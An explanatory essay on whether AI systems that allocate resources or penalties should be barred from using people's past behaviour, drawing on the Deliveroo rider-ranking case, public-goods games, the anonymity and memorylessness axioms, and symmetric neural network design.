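# Should AI systems that allocate resources or penalties be barred from using people's past behaviour?

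## Allocation rules, records and repeated dealings

An allocator is a rule or system that determines who gets which share of a resource, or who bears which penalty. Tax schedules are allocators, and so is software that ranks workers, sets credit limits or suspends accounts. Many allocators keep a record of each person, which is stored information about earlier conduct that the allocator or other people can use. An allocator conditions on past behaviour when its current treatment of a person depends on what that person did in earlier periods.

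Two constraints figure in the debate over whether AI allocators should be able to use people's past behaviour. Anonymity requires that swapping people's names swaps their treatment and changes nothing else. Memorylessness requires the allocator to decide from the present state alone, with no stored history. Anonymity promises some protection against favouritism, and memorylessness against a bad month affecting how a person is treated long afterwards. Opponents of these constraints worry that people often behave well because somebody will remember, so removing the memory may remove the good behaviour too.

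*Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes an allocator of this kind that the food-delivery company Deliveroo ran in Italy until November 2020. The software calculated how many riders would be needed to meet the coming week's demand and opened that many slots for booking. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., and the rest chose from the remaining slots from 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. The score came from two counts over the last fourteen working days, "reliability" and "participation". Reliability fell each time a rider booked a shift and did not log in within its first 15 minutes, but cancelling at least 24 hours ahead did not lower the score. Participation rose with availability between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when people order the most food.

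Three local trade unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Court of Bologna held that the booking system discriminated. A rider who missed a shift because of a strike or illness lost points just like one who simply failed to turn up. Fava (2021), in *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo*, doubts that the order was as historic as its admirers thought, because Deliveroo had already dropped the system and the judge relied on the harm the score could do without identifying any rider who had suffered it. Both points limit what the order changed in practice, but neither solves the design problem. The court objected that the record left out the reasons for absence. Deliveroo could have fixed this by adding the reasons, which would have required it to learn who was ill and who was on strike, or by no longer using the record.

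Other platforms still rank people by their past. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of Upwork, a freelance marketplace where a "Job Success Score" affects a worker's place in search results and so their chance of new projects. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires human oversight, transparency about automated decisions, and a right to explanation and review. None of the provisions Wang describes stops a platform from using old ratings.

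It helps to write the allocator as a function from what it observes to shares or penalties:

x = f(a, h, g)

Here x is the list of shares, one per person. The first input, a, is what each person has and does now. The second, h, is each person's own past conduct. The third, g, is the past of the group as a whole, such as last week's total of missed shifts with no names attached. Deliveroo's score was an example of h. The company could instead have used g, for instance by opening extra slots after a weekend with many no-shows, without knowing anything about any particular rider. A rule against personal records removes only h, whereas strict memorylessness also removes g.

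### The public fund game

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) studies allocation using a small game that illustrates the effect each input can have. Four people hold 10 coins each. Each privately decides how many to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The organiser multiplies the fund by 1.6, and an allocator divides the proceeds. Koster and colleagues also trained an AI allocator for the game, which had no memory.

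Each contributed coin grows to 1.6 coins. If the allocator splits the fund equally, each of the four people gets 0.4 of a coin, so the giver loses 0.6 and the others gain 0.4 each. If all four give everything, the fund grows from 40 coins to 64 and everyone ends with 16, compared with 10 if nobody gives. But each person does better by keeping their coins, whatever the others do. Under a proportional split, which returns 1.6 coins to the giver for every coin given, each person does better by giving.

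| One player's choice | Ends with, if the other three give everything | Ends with, if the other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split: gives 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Equal split: keeps 10 | 22 | 10 |
| Proportional split: gives 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Proportional split: keeps 10 | 10 | 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Under the equal split, the only equilibrium is for everybody to keep everything, which leaves all four worse off than they could be. Game theory is largely about such results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. The player who keeps 10 coins and collects 22 is free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. Under the proportional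 split, nobody can free ride, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to give everything.

In an experiment with 756 participants, Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over ten rounds under the equal split and rose under the proportional one, consistent with the arithmetic. The equal-split rounds always came first, which might have had some influence, but a larger experiment that varied the order of the rules produced nearly the same pattern.

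The proportional split looks less attractive when people start with different amounts, because it can preserve the inequality between them. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. It equals the average gap between two people drawn at random (allowing the same person twice), divided by twice the mean. For endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the average gap is 3 and the mean is 4, so the Gini coefficient is 3/8, or about 0.38. If all four give everything under the proportional split, they end with 16, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2, and the coefficient is unchanged. An equal split of the same fund would give each of them 6.4 and reduce the coefficient to zero, but the richest player would end with less than the 10 coins they started with, and so would have a reason to stay out.

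Simulations in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) suggest that when allocation is repeated, purely equal shares can weaken the incentive to contribute, while purely proportional shares can amplify early advantages and keep people with few resources at the bottom. An allocator that stores no records may therefore still carry the past forward, because what people receive in one round becomes part of what they have in the next.

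### When the past starts to matter

Neither split used a record of past behaviour. The proportional split gets the group to 64 coins using present contributions alone, and since that is the most the group can produce, adding a record could not raise the total.

Allocators need records of past behaviour mostly because a proportional split is often impractical. The allocator has to know what each person contributed before it divides the resource, and it has to be free to set each person's share accordingly. Deliveroo couldn't meet the first condition because it assigned slots before anyone could know who would miss a shift. A town can't meet the second with street lighting, because the lights also serve residents who dodged the tax. An allocator that can't reward conduct at the time can still reward it later.

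That requires a repeated game, in which the same people face the same kind of choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. At a discount factor of 0.9, the 16 coins a cooperating player expects next round are worth 14.4 now. At 0.2 they are worth 3.2, so a threat to withhold them does little to offset the 6 extra coins that a free rider among givers can take today.

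It also matters whether the allocator has a record of each person's behaviour or only of the group's total. The most obvious advantage of individual records is that they let an allocator penalise only the person responsible. Suppose the fund receives 30 coins when it should have received 40. An allocator that has only the total can close the fund for a round, but this punishes three innocent people along with what is presumably a single free rider. With individual records, it can exclude the free rider and leave the others alone.

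People also use each other's past behaviour when no allocator is involved. In direct reciprocity, you treat a person as they treated you. In indirect reciprocity, you treat a person as they treated others, which works only if information travels. It depends on reputation, which is what others believe about a person based on that person's record. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*: people act, observers judge the act and update the actor's standing, and those in good standing are more likely to get help later.

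Image scoring, the simplest rule of judgement in that literature, counts helping as good and refusing to help as bad, regardless of who asked. It needs only a first-order record, which covers a person's own acts but not the conduct of the people they dealt with. It therefore treats justified and unjustified refusals alike. Deliveroo's score had much the same limitation, since it counted absences without any information about the reasons for them.

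### Two uses of a record

An allocator might consult people's past behaviour for two reasons, which people often conflate when arguing about records. One is incentive, because a record can give people a reason to behave well if they know it will affect them later. The other is selection, because a record can help the allocator predict how people will behave and choose among them.

*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) compares a barber with a web service. A barber must take care over every customer, but since the customer will pay anyway, the barber is tempted to do the shave fast and badly. Economists call this moral hazard, and a reputation helps because a barber who does a sloppy shave today will lose customers later. A web service handles every request with the same program, so its provider isn't tempted to put less effort into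 any one request. But some services are better than others and buyers cannot tell which, a situation known as adverse selection. Past feedback helps there by giving the next buyer an estimate of the quality to expect.

In theory one can isolate either use of a record, selection or incentive. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* assumes that everyone already knows sellers' costs and abilities, so the record can influence only their effort. Actual markets mix the two uses, and separating them takes some luck. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied a market in which a change to the rating system reduced strategic bias in buyers' ratings. Buyers became significantly more satisfied with sellers, yet sellers did not leave the market at a higher rate. If better ratings had worked by driving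 out bad sellers, exits should have risen. The result suggests that the change worked as an incentive, and that the sellers who stayed tried harder. It is weaker evidence against selection in general, since buyers can move to better sellers without the worse ones closing down.

Erasing a record does different damage in the two cases. An allocator that used the record for selection loses information, but may be able to replace it with something current, such as a skills test. An allocator that used it as an incentive loses influence over behaviour even before the record is erased, because a barber who knows that next month's customers won't hear about today's haircuts can start hurrying now. A secret score can still help predict behaviour, but it cannot motivate people who don't know it exists.

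This helps explain Deliveroo's score, but also makes it look worse. Deducting points for illness could not make riders less ill, so at most it helped to predict who would turn up. Deducting points for a strike could well discourage striking. The unions went to court over that incentive, which might have worked perfectly.

### Performance loss

To say what a constraint costs, one needs a measure. Let V(π) be the result an allocator achieves with policy π once people have responded to it; V might be total coins, or total coins with a deduction for inequality, or anything else a designer cares about. Let V* be the best result over all policies, and V_C the best over the policies that satisfy constraint C. Then

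performance loss = (V* − V_C) / V*

which is the share of the best attainable result that the constraint gives up. Operations researchers use the same construction for fairness requirements. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) credits it to Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, who in 2011 introduced the "price of fairness" as a relative loss of efficiency.

In a single round of the public fund game with equal endowments, the highest attainable total is 64 coins. If the allocator must split the fund equally, self-interested players keep all their coins and the total is 40, so the performance loss is 24/64, or 37.5 percent. The match with the Gini coefficient above is a coincidence. Requiring the allocator to be memoryless does not reduce the total in this game if it may use the proportional split, which reaches 64 without a record.

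The percentage depends on the baseline. The players would have had their 40 coins without the fund, which can add 24 more. The forced equal split loses all 24, or 100 percent of the possible gain.

If an allocator can commit to its policy, a constraint cannot improve the best result it can achieve, because every policy that satisfies the constraint was already available without it. For example, an allocator with a full archive can always adopt the rule "ignore the archive". V_C is therefore never greater than V*, and the performance loss is never negative.

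This result has two limits. First, it holds for a fixed V, and someone who thinks that tracking people is itself a harm will include that harm in V. The best policy may then ignore the past anyway, so the constraint would sacrifice nothing. Second, the result concerns the best policy, which a designer may not find. A trained AI allocator with memory can do worse than one without if the extra information makes training harder, though this would not change the optimum.

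The argument depends most on the assumption that the allocator can commit to its policy. It requires people to respond to the announced policy in the same way whether or not the allocator could depart from it. Often they will not, because they expect the allocator to break its word. Jurca and Faltings mention the standard example of a monopolist who would like to commit to fighting every new competitor, but whom nobody believes, because fighting is expensive. An allocator that promises to overlook old offences can have the same trouble while it still holds the file, and deleting the file may be the only way to make the promise believable.

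## Anonymity: ignoring who people are

The anonymity axiom comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into a joint decision. An axiom here is a condition that a rule has to satisfy. Anonymity requires the result of a voting rule to depend on which votes were cast, not on who cast them. If Ana and Ben trade ballots, the result stays the same.

The classic use of the axiom is a theorem about majority rule that May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Some number of voters choose between x and y. Write 1 for a vote for x, −1 for a vote for y and 0 for no preference. The rule turns the list of votes into a result, which is also 1, −1 or 0, with 0 meaning a tie. May's conditions are:

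- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of votes.
- Anonymity: reordering the votes leaves the result unchanged.
- Neutrality: if every vote switches sides, the result switches sides.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one voter then moves towards x, x wins.

Majority rule satisfies all four conditions, and May showed that no other rule does. Anonymity means that only the number of votes of each kind can matter. Suppose x and y have equally many votes and the rule picks x. If every voter switches sides, y must win by neutrality. But the numbers of votes are the same as before, so by anonymity x must still win, which is a contradiction. Equal numbers therefore give a tie. Now suppose x leads by three votes to two. If one of the three had no preference, the result would be a tie. Restoring that vote moves one voter towards x, so x wins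 by positive responsiveness. Adding votes in this way covers every larger lead, and neutrality covers the cases where y is ahead.

The theorem fails without anonymity. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives the example of a majority vote that counts voter 1's ballot twice but still meets the other three conditions. Dictatorship also violates anonymity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out.

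The theorem covers only two options, which makes anonymity look more powerful than it is. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that with three or more options, many methods satisfy all of May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks. An allocator usually has far more than two possible outcomes. In that case, anonymity rules out favouritism towards particular people but leaves most other choices open.

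### From votes to shares

The result of a vote does not mention the voters, but the result of an allocation does, so the axiom needs a different form. If Ana and Ben trade places, their shares should trade places as well. Let d be a list with one entry per person, containing everything the allocator knows about that person, and let π be any reordering of the people. An allocator f is anonymous if

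f(πd) = πf(d)

for every d and every π. In words, relabelling the people relabels the shares and does nothing else. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, use this form of the axiom for methods of handing out indivisible objects, such as dorm rooms.

An anonymous allocator therefore treats identical people identically. If Ana's and Ben's entries are the same, swapping them leaves the list unchanged, so the shares stay the same. The axiom also requires the shares to swap, so they must be equal. But a rule can treat identical people identically without being anonymous, as *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2020) observes. For example, a rule that splits a fund equally when Ana and Ben contributed the same amount, and otherwise gives everything to Ana, meets this condition but is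 hardly impartial.

### Why anonymity permits reputation

Suppose a platform suspends anyone with three violations. Ana has three and Ben has none:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | wants to work |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | wants to work |

The platform suspends Ana, who has three violations. If we swap Ana's and Ben's names, Ben has the three violations and the platform suspends Ben instead. The rule passes the anonymity test because swapping the names swaps their entire records.

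The same is true of Deliveroo's booking system, where any two riders with the same reliability and participation scores could book at the same hour, whatever their names. The unions objected to what the score counted, which anonymity does not restrict. So a designer who wants to stop an allocator from using people's pasts against them needs a stronger condition.

### Unlinkability

One way to choose an anonymity condition is to ask which relabellings of people should make no difference. *Equitable voting rules* (2018) describes a voting rule by the set of reorderings of the voters that never change the result. May's axiom puts every reordering in that set, which is more than his conclusion needs. For an allocator with a history, one can enlarge the set instead of shrinking it.

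Ordinary anonymity applies the same relabelling to every column of the table. Suppose instead that each column may have its own. Someone could shuffle the names in week 1, shuffle them differently in week 2, and so on, and the shares would have to follow the labels in the present column only. Let h₁ to h_T be the past columns, a the present one, and σ₁ to σ_T and π any relabellings at all. The condition is

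f(σ₁h₁, …, σ_T h_T, πa) = πf(h₁, …, h_T, a)

Let π be the relabelling that leaves everybody in place. The right-hand side becomes the original list of shares, so shuffling any past column does not change what anyone receives. The past can affect shares only through the unordered contents of each column, such as "one violation in week 1, and one in week 2". This property is called unlinkability, because the allocator behaves as if it could not tell which present person did which past act.

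Unlinkability is much more demanding than ordinary anonymity. With four people and ten columns, ordinary anonymity covers 24 relabellings, while unlinkability covers 24 to the tenth power, or about 63 trillion. Unlinkability also breaks the links between past periods. Three violations by Ana in three different weeks look the same as one violation each by three people, so the three-violation rule fails the condition.

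A smaller example shows which rules based on past behaviour anonymity still allows. A platform has ten slots to divide this week between two riders, Ana and Ben, who each ask for six. Under a "record rule", the rider who missed fewer shifts last week gets six slots and the other gets four. If they missed the same number, each gets five. Under a "pooled rule", the platform keeps one slot in reserve for each shift that anyone missed last week and divides the rest equally.

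| Shifts missed last week (Ana, Ben) | Record rule: slots (Ana, Ben) | Pooled rule: slots (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 6, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 2, 0 | 4, 6 | 4, 4 |
| 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Both rules are anonymous. But the top line and the one below it differ only in the past column, and the record rule swaps Ana's and Ben's slots between them, which violates unlinkability. Any unlinkable rule has to give Ana and Ben the same number of slots here. Swapping their entries in last week's column must leave their shares unchanged, while swapping their entire rows must swap their shares. Because their requests this week are identical, both operations produce the same table, so the shares must be equal. If Ana had asked for six slots and Ben for two, an unlinkable rule could give Ana more, since their current requests would differ.

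In the notation of the previous section, unlinkability removes h, each person's own past, and keeps g, the past of the group. A person's conduct can still affect their own share, but only as part of the group's total. Under the pooled rule, Ben and Ana each lose a slot because Ben missed two shifts. Ben would have lost just as much if Ana had missed them instead.

That leaves some incentive in a pair but very little in a large group. If 1,000 riders share the burden of the reserve, a rider who misses a shift loses only a thousandth of a slot. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) describes the limiting case, a continuum of players who observe only one another's aggregate behaviour. One player's conduct doesn't change what the others observe, so nobody can detect or punish a deviation.

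The definition has a large loophole because it depends on what goes into the present column. If a designer adds an entry called "violations to date", the three-violation rule formally becomes unlinkable, since it now uses only present information. Unlinkability therefore protects people from their records only if someone controls what designers put in that column.

### Hidden identity and protected traits

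Privacy engineers use the words "anonymous" and "unlinkable" differently. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, call a person anonymous if an observer cannot identify them within a set of people, the anonymity set. They call two items unlinkable if the observer cannot sufficiently tell whether they are related. For instance, with ten possible senders, two messages are unlinkable if the observer puts the chance that they share a sender at close to one in ten.

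These definitions concern what an observer can find out, whereas the axioms concern what a rule does with its inputs. A teacher who marks signed exams strictly by the answer key satisfies the anonymity axiom, although she knows every student's name. A program that always gives the largest share to account 17 violates it, even if nobody knows who holds that account.

Hiding people's names does not prevent them from having reputations. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that someone who keeps using the same pseudonym, a name used in place of a real one, can build a reputation under it. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) gives "x9z32vb" as an example of an artificial identifier. A seller known to buyers only by such a string could still have five years of ratings and lose business over a bad one.

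Hiding identity would provide unlinkability only if people took a new pseudonym in every period, and even that might not be enough. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that all correct personal data provide some linkability. A rider who works only on Friday evenings, always from the same street, is easy to recognise under a new name. But if the scheme works, riders do not have to trust the allocator to ignore the links between their pseudonyms, because it never receives them.

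Game theorists use "anonymity" in another sense. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) models anonymity among players, which concerns what strangers know about each other rather than how an allocator treats them.

Anonymity does not prevent discrimination by sex or race. If the allocator's data include sex, "pay men double" is an anonymous rule, because the entry for sex moves with the rest of the row. Deleting that entry would stop the allocator from using it directly, but the allocator could still favour account 17. An allocator can therefore protect against favouritism without protecting against discrimination by trait, and vice versa.

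### Networks that treat players symmetrically

An AI allocator can have ordinary anonymity built in. A standard neural network repeatedly computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through simple curves, using weights set during training. If the network takes four players' data through four separate sets of inputs, each position has its own weights, so training might produce a network that underpays whoever happens to be Player 2.

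Koster and colleagues avoided this with a graph network, which represents each player as a point and each ordered pair of players as an arrow between their points.

1. Each point holds three numbers for the current round: the player's endowment, the player's contribution, and the ratio of contribution to endowment.
2. For each arrow, the network computes a message from the numbers at its two ends. It uses the same function for every arrow.
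3. Each point adds up its incoming messages, and another function, also the same for every player, combines the sum with the point's own numbers.
4. A second round of such steps reduces each point to a single score, s. The network converts the scores into shares of the fund with the softmax formula, in which player i receives exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all four players. The shares are positive and add up to 1.

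A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and the system applies the same functions to every player's numbers. Swapping Ana's numbers with Ben's therefore swaps their scores, and so their shares. Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance, and in allocation it is known as the anonymity axiom. It holds whatever the weights are, so the designers do not need to test for it after training.

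The restriction is easiest to see in a single layer that turns four contributions into four scores by weighted sums. Without symmetry the layer has 16 weights, one for each combination of a contribution and a score. With symmetry it has two:

sᵢ = A × (player i's contribution) + B × (sum of the others' contributions)

The network can learn how much a player's own contribution should count and how much the other players' should, but it has no weight that applies only to a particular player, such as Player 2. It can still treat rich and poor players differently because endowment is one of its inputs.

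Koster and colleagues write that this symmetry, coupled with the lack of memory, bars the allocator from tracking a player's history of contributions. The lack of memory is what prevents the tracking. If each point had a running tally of its player's past contributions, the network would be just as symmetric, but it could learn to punish people for what they did five rounds ago.

Graph networks also have a global input that all players share, which Koster and colleagues left empty. A designer who wanted unlinkability but still wanted to use the group's past could put last round's total contribution there. Every player's score could then depend on the group's past, but a player's own past could affect it only as part of that total.

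### Two identical claimants and one item

The network gives identical players identical scores, so two identical claimants get half each. That works for coins, but not for a single Friday evening shift that both Ana and Ben want.

No deterministic anonymous rule can choose between Ana and Ben, because their rows are identical. Suppose a rule gives the shift to Ana. If we swap the two rows, anonymity requires the shift to go to Ben. But the swap leaves the table unchanged, so a deterministic rule must give the shift to Ana again. Without using chance, an anonymous rule can only give the shift to neither of them, which wastes it. Alphabetical order would break the tie, but it would always favour Ana over Ben.

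The standard solution is a lottery. Ben Zaquen and Holzman study random serial dictatorship, which draws an order of people at random and lets each in turn take their favourite among the remaining objects. With two people and one shift, this is a coin toss. They consider settings with at least two people and two objects, in which everybody prefers any object to nothing. They show that for up to three people, random serial dictatorship is the only method that avoids wasteful assignments, gives people with the same preferences the same chances, and never rewards anyone for misreporting preferences. The same is true for four people and four objects. In every other case with four or more people, other methods meet these conditions too. So treating equals fairly generally requires chance, but in larger groups these conditions don't determine which lottery to use.

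The alternative is to look for a difference in the claimants' pasts. If Ana worked last Friday, Ben could have this one. Taking turns is anonymous, since the rule would favour Ana if the histories were reversed, but it violates unlinkability. Given two identical present claims, an unlinkable allocator has to toss the coin again, even if Ben has lost every toss so far.

When the same item is allocated repeatedly, taking turns seems fairer than tossing a coin. Over ten Fridays, two riders who take turns get five shifts each. Ten coin tosses split the shifts evenly only about 25 percent of the time, and about 11 percent of the time one rider gets eight or more. On a large platform, some riders will certainly have such runs of bad luck. If 1,000 pairs of riders each toss for a shift five weeks running, one rider will lose every time in about 62 of the pairs. Knowing that each toss was fair is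 unlikely to console those riders, and an unlinkable allocator cannot identify them to make up for their losses.

The case for the lottery is stronger when the item comes up only once, or when people's pasts differ in conduct rather than in what they have received. Taking turns needs only a list of who got which shift, which the allocator already has because it handed out the shifts. With a conduct record, the allocator again has to ask whether Ben missed a shift because he was ill. Breaking ties by conduct also gives small differences a lot of weight. If Ana and Ben are otherwise identical, Ben could lose the whole shift over a single late login last spring, though nobody would think it worth more than a small deduction. A coin toss avoids these errors, but it also gives nobody a reason to turn up on time.

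Real claimants are seldom identical, and one of them may need the shift more. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) considers repeated allocation in which the aim is for people to report their urgency truthfully, so that the resource goes to whoever needs it most. Karma is a balance that people can spend to win now or save for later. A platform could use a simpler scheme of this kind, giving the loser of each coin toss a voucher that wins the next tie. Ben's voucher would be an entry in the present column, so the allocator could honour it without keeping a list of past tosses, although the voucher itself would record one of them.

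## Memorylessness: ignoring what came before

An allocator is memoryless if it always makes the same decision in the same present state, regardless of what came before. Suppose the present state consists of this week's requests, and Ana asks for six slots. A memoryless platform gives her the same number of slots whether she missed ten shifts last year or none.

In the notation x = f(a, h, g), where a is the present, h is each person's own past and g is the past of the group, the condition is

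f(a, h, g) = f(a, h′, g′)

for every present a and any two pasts. If the allocator uses a lottery, the chances have to match but the outcomes need not, so tossing a coin for a shift is memoryless. Researchers also call such a policy Markovian. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, contrast it with a non-Markovian policy, which can respond to the whole sequence of earlier states and decisions.

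A memoryless rule can change over time, because the date is part of the present. For example, a platform can open more slots in December than in June. A rule can also stay fixed and still depend on the past, such as one that always suspends anyone with three violations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) uses "stationary" for a rule that does not vary with time and "state-dependent" for one that uses only the current state. The allocator that Koster and colleagues trained for the public fund game has both properties, so a single chart of its policy holds for all ten rounds.

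Deleting data neither guarantees memorylessness nor is necessary for it. A lender can delete its log of missed payments and keep using the credit score it computed from them. A platform can archive ten years of its riders' violations and still allocate slots using only this week's requests. That platform is memoryless, but a software update could make it start using the archive, and its riders might never find out.

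### What counts as the present state

Memorylessness has the same loophole as unlinkability. The three-violation rule complies if a count of violations is entered as present information. The count can stop at 3, since further violations don't change the rule's outcome.

Alamdari and colleagues describe the general construction, which they call memory augmentation. It adds a memory m to the state s and updates it at each step:

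new m = μ(old m, latest decision, new s)

The function μ can be anything, and if m may grow without limit, m can be the whole history, which makes every rule memoryless. A finite memory is more restrictive. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it can hold a measure of how people have fared only if the measure takes finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute it from the history. The capped count, which takes four values, meets these conditions, but an uncapped count does not. The researchers add that real systems may not run long enough to reach the limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows that a total giving less weight to older events also stays within fixed bounds. Limiting the size of the memory therefore offers people little protection.

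A credit score can summarise much of a person's past behaviour in one number. In a lending simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, each applicant's score is their probability of repaying. It rises by 0.1 when they repay a loan and falls by 0.1 when they default. Someone who started at 0.8 and defaulted twice now has 0.6, and so does someone who started at 0.4 and repaid twice. Memorylessness forbids the bank from treating these two applicants differently, because it can look only at their current scores. Still, an applicant whom the bank refuses because of two old defaults is unlikely to feel that it has ignored the past.

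Even money can serve as a record of past behaviour. *Money is memory* (Kocherlakota, 1996) compares economies in which people hold money with economies in which they know the full histories of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. Any allocation that is feasible with money is also feasible with memory, but the reverse is true only in some environments. Kocherlakota concludes that money is equivalent to a primitive form of memory. A seller who sees that a buyer has 50 coins can infer that the buyer probably did something useful for somebody, but not what or when.

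So a requirement of memorylessness is meaningful only if it lists the variables that the state may contain. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, complain that researchers usually choose these variables case by case, and they propose a principle. Two histories belong to the same state if they leave every player with the same options and the same preferences about what to do next, provided the other players also ignore the difference. They describe this idea as "bygones are bygones". In the public fund game with 10 fresh coins each round, nothing that happened earlier affects what anyone can do or earn now, so all histories of a given length belong to one state, whether or not anyone free rode last round.

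Their principle is elegant, but I would not write it into a regulation.

The restriction is fragile, because a tiny change in payoffs can undo it. If each old violation changed a rider's present earnings by a hundredth of a penny, riders with different records would be in different states, and the restriction would exclude nothing. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge this and reply that minor causes should have minor effects, so behaviour should stay close to what it would be without the change. A regulator would then have to decide how small an effect must be to count as minor.

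The principle also does little to address the worry that old mistakes follow people around. It rules out punishment that serves only as an incentive, but it still allows past behaviour to be used as information. Maskin and Tirole note that when players do not know one another's preferences, the appropriate version of their concept allows players to update their beliefs from behaviour. A platform unsure which riders are reliable could therefore keep using old absences as evidence.

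A more practical test is whether someone could measure the variable today without consulting a record. Ana's request, her skills test result and the coins in her hand pass this test, but her violation count and credit score don't. A bank balance is hard to classify because it is an entry in a ledger, yet most people would call it present wealth.

### What the list costs

The performance loss also depends on the choice of variables. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions, the present state and the current decision determine the chances of what happens next. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts the classic result that, for the usual objectives, some memoryless policy is as good as any policy with memory. If the state contains everything relevant, ignoring the past does not reduce performance. However, the result treats people as part of the environment,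 so it does not cover those who behave well today because they expect the allocator to remember.

The loss can be large when the allocator sees only part of the state. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) notes that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, although it came within 20 percent in 60 percent of the instances tested. A little memory sometimes closes the gap, as in a maze described in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that needs only one bit, a single yes-or-no entry. These are abstract planning problems, so we can infer little from the percentages about shifts or loans.

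Memory can also matter because the goal concerns the past. Alamdari and colleagues imagine distributing 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each throughout. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B gets none for two months. A distributor who sees only this month's requests cannot tell which country is behind. The algorithm of COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID vaccines, took past allocations as an input. Past allocations record what countries received rather than how they behaved, so a list of permitted inputs could include them and still exclude past behaviour.

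### Traces of the past

Even with a strict list, the past still has some effect on allocations, because it helped to produce the present. Suppose players in the public fund game keep their coins from round to round, and an earlier penalty cut Ana's 10 coins to 5. Under the proportional split, she can give at most 5 coins and get back 8, while Ben can give 10 and get back 16. The allocator is still memoryless, because it would treat anyone who gave 5 coins the same way. Taking wealth off the list would not help Ana, because the proportional split depends only on contributions, which are limited by wealth. An allocator with a record of the penalty could at least adjust for it.

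When people draw on a shared resource, their past behaviour affects how much is left to allocate. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an allocator hands out units from a common pool of 200 to four players. Each player keeps some units and returns the rest, which grow by 40 percent when returned. In one example from the paper's materials, each player receives 50 units, and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool falls to 58.8, so an equal split next round gives everyone at most 14.7, including the player who returned 28. The allocator can work without a record of who returned what, but the depletion still limits how much it can hand out.

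How a memoryless rule treats illness depends very much on how finely the list describes it. Suppose two patients need a liver transplant equally urgently and would benefit equally, but one has alcohol-related liver disease and the other has an inherited condition. If the list includes the diagnosis, the rule can rank the drinker lower. If it includes only urgency and expected benefit, the rule has to treat them alike. Past drinking could still count against a patient by reducing the expected benefit, and a hospital could exclude that effect only by ignoring some of its medical evidence.

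A trained model may use traces of the past that nobody intended it to use. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier, as a folded page corner guarantees that the page once lay flat. They trained software agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path collected more reward than an agent with 64 weights that saw no path. The path also showed the agent where to go, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. In a more relevant experiment, the path formed as the agent moved, and they again found evidence that agents used it in place of internal memory, though nobody had designed them to.

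An allocator will usually have weaker clues to past behaviour. A rider who asks only for unpopular shifts may have got used to them when a low score left no other shifts to choose from. A model trained to predict missed shifts could learn to give such riders fewer slots, partly recreating the old ranking from this week's requests.

When the allocator is a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, it can be unclear what counts as part of the allocator. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, may contain nothing about Ana, but the model also reads a context window, the text it receives when it produces an answer. If that text includes her last twelve shifts, the allocator is using her record. Clearing the window does not prevent this if the agent saves notes about her shifts to a file and reads them next week.

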